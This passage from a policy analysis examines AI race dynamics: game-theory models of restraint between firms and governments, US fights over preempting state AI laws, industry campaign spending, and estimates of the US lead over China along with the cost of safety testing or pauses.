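Information seems to have opposite effects in the 2013 and 2026 models because it is about different things in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, and nobody can reward restraint afterwards. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn how their rivals are behaving and can respond. A public ranking that shows two developers almost level could encourage both to take more risk, while a report that both are keeping to an agreed pace could help them keep to it. One inspection might reveal both kinds of information, so an evaluator may need to confirm that a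 company is complying without publishing exactly how capable its models are.

Faster detection can also backfire when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm fears that the other may never be willing to stop. If a firm can soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for proof before stopping, and if both firms wait, neither stops. In one example, a firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The two may still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will follow almost at once. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do more harm than good, although this result depends on the model's exact assumptions.

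Two industry leaders have described their own position in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, as Fudenberg and Koh report. Such statements don't commit a company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

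### Two governments choosing how strictly to regulate

Governments face a similar choice if each fears that its own rules will help the other country. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, also models the two countries as players in a game. The version below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

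Each government chooses strict or lax rules for its developers. If only one country chooses lax rules, it gains b from getting ahead and the other loses b. Lax rules in either country expose each of them to an expected harm of h, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. The risk is the same whether one country or both are lax because, as in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from the most advanced system.

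| This government | Other government | Payoff to this government | If b = 2 and h = 1 | If b = 2 and h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lax | Strict | b − h | 1 | −1 |
| Strict | Lax | −b − h | −3 | −5 |
| Lax | Lax | −h | −1 | −3 |

When h is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other government is strict, a government gets 1 from lax rules and 0 from strict ones. If the other is lax, it gets −1 from lax rules and −3 from strict ones. Each government so chooses lax rules whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. A promise to be strict isn't credible unless something punishes a government for breaking it.

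When h is 3, the game becomes a coordination game, often called a stag hunt. A government now prefers strict rules if the other is strict, since 0 is better than −1, but it still prefers lax rules if the other is lax, so there are two equilibria, one where both are strict and one where both are lax. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once h is larger than b.

A coordination game still requires trust. In this one, a government does better with strict rules only if it thinks the probability that the other will be strict is at least b ÷ h, or 67%. If falling behind cost 8 instead of 2, the required probability would rise to 89%. A government that fears losing the race therefore needs to be much surer that the other will be strict, although the game doesn't become a prisoner's dilemma.

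*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the probability of disaster from its size. If W is the value of winning the race and D is the loss from a disaster, both sides can rationally hold back once the probability of disaster is above a threshold of W ÷ (W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay concludes that an agreement between the United States and China is possible in principle at levels of risk that several company heads already accept. One reader replied that the prize could look as large as the loss to some people, such as a leader who expects advanced AI to extend their own life. That would raise the threshold to 50% or higher.

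A third game is possible if each lax country adds its own danger. If the added danger from a second lax country would harm each government by more than b, strict rules are the better choice even when the other country is lax. Governments would then have no reason to wait for each other before adopting strict rules, much as the leader in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* slows down alone.

### What the models leave out

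**Domestic politics.** The table treats each government as having a single set of aims. But much of the gain from lax rules goes to developers and their investors, who can lobby for them, while a disaster would harm everyone. Officials may act as if h were smaller than it is when they face an election before a disaster is likely to happen. Public worry about AI could push them the other way by making strict rules popular.

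**Many players.** A company or government with several rivals has to trust all of them. Suppose one of five developers needs to be 67% sure that the other four will all pace. If it is 90% sure of each one, and their decisions are independent, it is only 66% sure that all four will. The players are also unequal, but most of the results above assume that they start from a tie or have the same prospects. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on races between countries, a lagging country that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. That would give a clear leader some room to be careful.

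**Spillovers.** As described earlier, followers can copy much of a leader's work. This makes racing less rewarding for the leader, which keeps less of the lead it invests in, but it also helps followers catch up if the leader waits. Leaders can also use spillovers in bargaining. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries with a lagging rival in exchange for a promise to stay out of a particular technology. Safety research can spread in the same way, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* sets the rate of safety progress in advance, so firms can't affect it. If researchers need the newest models to make progress on safety, slowing development would also slow that progress.

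These models assume that the players agree on how dangerous the technology is, but experts disagree. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. Competitive pressure scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with the highest of the 24 risks. On average, those who rated it estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and about 7% if they took pragmatic precautions.

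These figures are opinions and don't show that competition makes companies less careful. The specialists rated only risks in their own areas, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. The survey also defines catastrophe broadly, to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion.

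This kind of disagreement can be enough to prevent restraint. Suppose one government puts h at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The sceptical government chooses lax rules whatever the other does. The worried one would have been strict with a strict partner, but it knows the other will be lax, so it chooses lax rules too. Both would have preferred strict rules in both countries. More trust wouldn't help, because the sceptical government's choice doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do. It would need either evidence that the danger is greater than it thinks or a penalty for being lax.

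## How the race with other countries changes law-making

Fear of falling behind China has weakened some American AI rules, most clearly those that a president can change alone. It has had less effect in Congress, which has repeatedly declined to override state AI laws, and it explains little about the rules China has made for its own developers. The argument's last claim, that rivalry makes governments hesitate to regulate, is therefore true of some decisions. It is hard to tell how many, because companies and politicians cite China whether or not it affects their decisions.

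### An argument first used against antitrust law

American technology companies were warning about China years before ChatGPT, mostly to resist competition and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in April 2018 included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collects similar examples from 2017 to 2023. In 2019, Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said people realised that nobody was going to break up China's big companies. In September 2021, twelve former security officials wrote that American antitrust law would help China compete, and a week later the press revealed their ties to large technology companies.

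By 2023, people were citing competition with China to argue against limits on AI itself. That April, Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, said that a pause in AI development would help China. Sankar noted that China already required its models to "display socialist characteristics", and worried that such constraints could become the world's standard. He treated China's strict rules as a reason for America to keep developing AI, whereas opponents of regulation more often say that China's developers face fewer rules.

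Most entries in the timeline are quotations. They show that people with an interest in weak regulation kept mentioning China, but not that this changed any legislator's vote. The antitrust bills of 2021 failed, but they also faced heavy lobbying on other grounds, and some Democrats worried about their effect on content moderation.

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 cites recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. According to AI Now Institute, the act emphasised restrictions on Chinese technology, so it is weak evidence that rivalry removes safeguards in the United States. Rivalry also led President Biden to restrict American investment in Chinese technology in 2023. In 2021, he had cited foreign monopolies as a reason for more competition among American companies.

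### What companies asked for in 2025

The argument became much more closely tied to official policy in 2025. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The paper documents this belief in the companies' advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan.

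OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could harm the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a national law that would override, or preempt, state rules affecting frontier models. Anthropic also supported American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

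Two months after these submissions, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. President Trump had already revoked Biden's AI safety order in January, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, and had ordered a plan to secure American dominance. Google welcomed that goal in its submission, using the president's own words. The timing of the vote fits the theory that companies persuaded politicians, but the companies were replying to a government that had already said what it wanted.

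Abiri shows that companies and officials made the same argument and that it was useful to both, but not who influenced whom or whether the administration would have deregulated anyway. Trump's decision in May 2026 to postpone a voluntary review of new models is stronger evidence that the race affected policy, because he gave the lead over China as his reason at the time and then signed a weaker order. He may also have had other reasons.

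### Three attempts to stop the states

With no general federal AI law, states have passed their own. Republican leaders and the White House tried three times in 2025 to stop them.

| Attempt | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, May–July 2025 | Stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Passed by the House, removed by the Senate 99–1 |
| Defence bill, November–December 2025 | Block state AI laws | Dropped by Republicans |
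| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some federal money | Signed, but unable to repeal a state law |

Senator Ted Cruz was the leading advocate of the moratorium. Announcing a hearing in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Large technology companies and venture capitalists also wanted relief from state laws. Many governors and state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did child-safety groups. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared that it would override her state's protections for musicians and children. She negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium.

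The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was, since Cruz himself voted for removal only after his compromise collapsed. Still, even in a Senate with a Republican majority, a warning about China did not outweigh conservative concerns about children and states' powers.

Republicans tried again in November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Some offered to exempt state laws on child protection and fraud, but Republicans still dropped the proposal from the annual defence bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

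Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told other officials to identify burdensome laws and consider withholding some broadband grants. David Sacks, his AI adviser, defended the order. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that a president could not override state law this way. Only Congress or a court can do that, so the order could mainly put pressure on states through the threat of lawsuits and lost money.

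Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. This was a more careful position than a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI regulation, because states could keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could still decide where data centres go.

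### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work. The bill would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years and, in return, require audits of the largest frontier developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

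The audits would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the developer was following the law and whether its plan was good enough, then send the results to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

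A developer that avoided an audit or misled the auditor could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued, or $365 million over a full year. A company just above the revenue threshold could hardly ignore that sum, but it is only about 0.5% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its latest quarterly rate.

CAISI would receive up to $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). State attorneys general could see the companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal standard alongside the Justice Department, so a federal administration that lost interest could not end enforcement on its own.

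Trahan's office says the act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and uses "preempt" only for other state laws. Roll Call points out that the bill doesn't make this distinction. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concludes that the preemption wording could cover all three laws. Under the act, states could enforce the national rule but could not pass a stronger one.

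The draft act would override some other laws and put weaker rules, or none, in their place. California requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The act would override that law and require transparency reports only from frontier developers. Voluntary standards would replace part of California's requirement to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. State laws on how people use AI would remain in force, and people could still bring ordinary lawsuits over defective products.

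Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already started advertising against it in Trahan's state. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the federal protections too weak to justify what states would give up.

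Some technology companies disliked the auditing requirements in the draft federal bill. NetChoice, an industry lobby group, supported the effort in general but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that could expose trade secrets. LawAI, a legal research organisation, called the draft the best federal framework yet but advised Congress not to pass it as written. It would support a similar bill with narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

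The sponsors also appealed to national leadership when promoting the act, which would make audits mandatory. Obernolte said the act would keep the United States ahead in AI, and Trahan said it would help the country set the world's standard.

### The case for one national rule

Some good reasons for a national rule don't depend on competition with China. A developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state, so California can't change how that model is built for Californians alone. If California demands extra safety work, people in Ohio share the benefits and drawbacks even though they can't vote for California's legislators. The federal government also has access to classified intelligence and most of the country's weapons expertise, which a state would struggle to match.

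Differences between state rules also cost companies money, which is especially hard on small ones. If complying with each state's rules cost a developer $2 million a year, complying with all fifty sets would cost $100 million. That is less than Anthropic spends on compute in an average day, but more than most start-ups could afford. Exempting small developers would remove much of this burden without overriding any state's laws. Most frontier safety rules already focus on large companies, so the complaint about cost applies better to laws such as California's on training data.

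The state laws on frontier AI are also less of a patchwork than companies have warned. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Because the state laws are similar, a national standard would be fairly easy to write, but it would save companies less than if the laws differed widely.

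The harder disagreement is over whether states may add to the national rule. Carson objects that the draft makes that rule a maximum rather than a minimum. Trahan's office compares the draft's shared enforcement to the Clean Air Act's, but that law generally lets states set stricter limits on factories. A national minimum would give every American some protection and leave states free to respond to new dangers, but it would not give developers the single set of duties they want.

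The three-year limit is a compromise between these positions, though three years is a long time in AI. Under the draft, CAISI's authority would expire at the same time as preemption. Congress would need to act again to keep the federal system. If it failed to agree, the states would regain their powers, but much of the federal oversight would end.

### What the campaign money bought

While Congress argued, the industry tried to influence who was elected to it. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

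The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

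Both networks have a commercial interest in the result. Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A leading developer can afford audits more easily than a newcomer, so the accusation is worth taking seriously. But OpenAI's backers would also gain from a law that removed state rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the same race with China but on opposite sides of this fight, which suggests that international rivalry alone doesn't determine what a developer wants from regulators.

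The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

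The networks then avoided most close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers told him the public had turned against AI. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

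Election results may understate the influence of the money. Leading the Future followed the example of a cryptocurrency group that had punished candidates who opposed its preferred rules. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target, election results won't show it. But the threat did not stop Illinois from passing a frontier safety bill in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

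### Congress after the midterms

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither general preemption of state AI laws nor mandatory audits for frontier developers. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others had introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from their draft. It would require independent audits and incident reports under uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire, but its sponsors could reintroduce it.

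Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). At about the same time, News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a relatively weak one on electricity costs. If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, which frustrates Leading the Future, and developers still have no federal regulator, which frustrates Public First.

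Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. This doesn't show majority support for frontier safety rules, since many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs.

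AI has since become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate's Democrats. Senator Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates asking for a plan to regulate AI from their first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested outside evaluation of models, a special Senate committee and possibly a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

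Van Hollen also wants stronger export controls, so he treats competition with other countries as compatible with stricter rules at home. He would also give the Senate a chance to vote on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill from the period when technology companies were citing China to argue against such reform.

Hickok and Rotenberg, who run a policy centre on AI, are more concerned about how Congress makes its decisions. Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors in 2023, and they want the next leader to conduct it in public. Whoever wins will still need Trump's signature to pass a law, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. The new majority can therefore hold hearings and block preemption much more easily than it can pass a law of its own.

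### Whether Europe and China are lowering their standards

If countries were racing to lower their standards, each would tend to relax its rules after a rival did. The European Union comes closest to this pattern. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and strict duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed delaying these duties to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The EU's legislators settled on those dates in 2026.

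European lawmakers also faced pressure from abroad. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In these disputes, Europe worried at least as much about falling behind the United States as about China.

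But the EU also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready. It postponed the duties instead of repealing them, and it left in place the main duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had started in August 2025. Frontier developers therefore gained much less than companies that use AI in hiring, banking or machinery.

China fits the pattern less well. It has had binding national rules for generative AI since August 2023. Companies must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence opinion, and their models' output must conform to "core socialist values". These rules protect the Communist Party's control over information, which the Party would want with or without an American competitor.

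China has softened its AI rules to serve its economic ambitions. Regulators published a draft in April 2023, then removed some of its demands and exempted research and products that companies do not offer to the public. But China did not follow the United States towards deregulation in 2025. That September, it began requiring labels on AI-generated content.

In November 2026, China's government said it would speed up AI legislation. The announcement weakens the idea that American deregulation forces China to deregulate too, but it is not yet a law. China's cabinet included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan.

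## Whether oversight would cost a country its lead

Reporting and testing rules like those in California's SB 53 would probably shorten the United States' lead over China by a few days. A rule that stopped research for 90 days after every new model could shorten it by months, and the lead in model capability is only about three to nine months. The warning that accountability would give China the lead is therefore wrong for light rules but plausible for long compulsory pauses.

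The argument behind the warning has five premises:

1. A lead in AI brings a lasting advantage.
2. The lead depends on private spending.
3. Oversight reduces that spending or slows the use of what it buys.
4. The loss is large enough to forfeit the lead.
5. Losing the lead would be worse than leaving developers unaccountable.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together only a 33% chance.

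### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has a wide lead in compute. It has acquired 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China has about 10%, according to Epoch AI figures reported in October in a Taiwanese news story, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The figures since 2022 give a ratio of about seven to one, and Dan Wang gives roughly the same ratio in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

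The largest individual sites differ even more. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could use. They then inferred which chips filled the racks from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and installation.

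Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in China has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. Together these equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much capacity. This is not the ratio between the two countries, because two other Chinese sites may be slightly bigger than Horinger and a country can spread its chips over many sites. The paper projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

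The two countries are much closer on capability scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of the best open-weight model. That model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on December 3, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

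Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap on cybersecurity tasks at six to seven months. Wang thinks American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones overall.

The United States leads in revenue, with OpenAI and Anthropic earning about ten times as much as China's six leading AI firms. Adoption is harder to measure. Chinese models drew most of the activity on OpenRouter in July, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that large businesses still use them less than closed American models. China is well ahead in installing factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024 and about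 34,000 in the United States. Most of these robots do not run on frontier systems, but a country with more of them has more places to use better AI.

| Measure | Estimate | Who leads, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | US, about 7 to 1 |
| Very large data centres | Colossus 2 and Horinger | US, about 14 to 1 |
| General capability, December 2026 | Best closed model 368, best open-weight model 337 | US, by 93 days |
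| Cybersecurity capability, October 2026 | Closed and open-weight models | US, by 6–7 months |
| AI revenue | Two American firms and six Chinese firms | US, about 10 to 1 |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | US about 34,000, China about 295,000 | China, about 9 to 1 |

### Why the measures disagree

Adding compute improves a model slowly. In early scaling studies, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05, so seven times the compute cuts a model's loss by only about 9%. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American ones paid to discover. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one flagship product, but it can't make as many products or reach as many customers. If the comparison is right, a chip shortage should hurt China's AI revenue more than the quality of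 its best model, which fits the figures above.

China's share also depends on the unit used. It has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, because it relies on weaker chips. H100 equivalents rate chips by their peak operations per second, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. But serving users also depends heavily on memory, so a chip can be better at that than its rating suggests.

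The measured capability gap between models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The analysis predates the newest models. Easy tests also hide differences, because models that have nearly mastered a test get similar scores. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5 on tests from their period. Harder tests may separate models with such close scores.

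The size of the gap also depends on the date of the comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its weights on November 4. By December 3 it had fallen another 29 days behind because nobody had released a better open-weight model. A strong release could shrink the gap immediately.

Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers have started keeping their best models closed. If so, the gap between the two countries is smaller than his figure. American developers may also have stronger models they have not released, which would make the gap larger.

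### Whether a lead lasts, and who pays for it

A lead of a few months can have lasting effects if a country uses it well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those bugs will stay fixed when Chinese developers have a similar model. An attacker with the same head start could have broken into important systems and left hidden ways to return.

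Anthropic also expects a lead to be self-reinforcing. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help build their successors. AI is doing more of this work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

So far, though, the capability gap has not clearly widened. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But trends this short often don't last, and Mozilla has long campaigned for open software.

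The compute lead looks more durable. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI calculates that even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Private companies pay for most of the American lead. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. But the lead also depends on export controls, Taiwanese factories and foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, who move to the United States for higher pay and more compute. A small fall in spending would not end the lead. If American companies had bought 10% less compute since 2022, the ratio of seven to one would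 be 6.3 to one.

### What reporting and testing cost

Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety rules, roughly estimated their cost in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law as they stood in 2025. They mainly required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

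He started with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, and guessed their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the testing, because it would pay higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1%. He added another 1% for possible later demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

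Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times China's compute. If rules add 2% to the cost of training, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's (10 ÷ 1.02).

His arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are weak. No single training run is known to have cost close to $25 billion. Testing that costs $25 million would be 3.6% of the cost of a $0.7 billion run, like the one estimated earlier for Grok 4. A better comparison is with everything a company spends on developing models. For OpenAI, that may be about $25 billion of compute in 2026, which brings the figure back to 0.1%. The larger estimate of 1% is based on informal conversations, and nobody seems to have checked it against company accounts.

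A percentage is easier to compare with the lead if we convert it into time. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. An added cost sets a developer back by the time it takes compute to grow by the same proportion:

days lost = 365 × ln(1 + added cost) ÷ ln(2.5)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the added cost is a fraction, so 2% is 0.02.

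| Added cost of training | What remains of a tenfold compute lead | Days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 times | 4 |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 8 |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 38 |
| 100% | 5 times | 276 |

Alexander's conclusion would hold even if his estimate of the cost were much too low. If the true cost were 10%, the United States would lose a little over five weeks, which is less than half of 93 days, the shortest estimate of its capability lead. The cost would have to reach about 26% to use up that lead.

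Testing would cost small developers a larger share of their budgets. The Chinese developer MiniMax had expenses of $314 million in nine months, so $25 million of annual testing would be about 6% of its annualized expenses. SB 53 already exempts small companies from its heavier requirements.

Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. If the theft of a model could erase a 93-day lead, a rule that slowed developers by eight days would make up for the delay by reducing the chance of theft by nine percentage points. Alexander also argues that a small accident could cause a panic and lead to much harsher rules. Nobody knows how likely either event is, so he concludes that the overall effect of these rules on the race could be positive or negative.

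### What months of waiting cost

By the formula above, a 90-day halt is equivalent to a 25% increase in training costs, which is over ten times Alexander's upper figure for testing.

The table subtracts a single wait from four estimates of the lead. It assumes that American developers make no progress during the wait and that Chinese developers carry on at full speed.

| Estimate of the lead | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
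|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026) | 63 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| 4 months (average for open-weight models in 2026) | 92 days | 62 days | 32 days |
| 6½ months (cybersecurity) | 168 days | 138 days | 108 days |
| 9 months (Wang's higher figure) | 244 days | 214 days | 184 days |

A single 90-day wait would not use up the whole lead under any of these estimates, but under the shortest it would leave almost none of it. Whether later waits add to the loss depends on which activities the rule stops.

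If developers had to wait 90 days before releasing a model but could keep using it for research, each model would reach customers 90 days late. The delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next, because research would continue during the wait, and the developer's private lead might not shrink at all. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to study the new model or train on its outputs. If half of their progress depended on American releases, a 90-day wait would reduce the public lead by only about 45 days.

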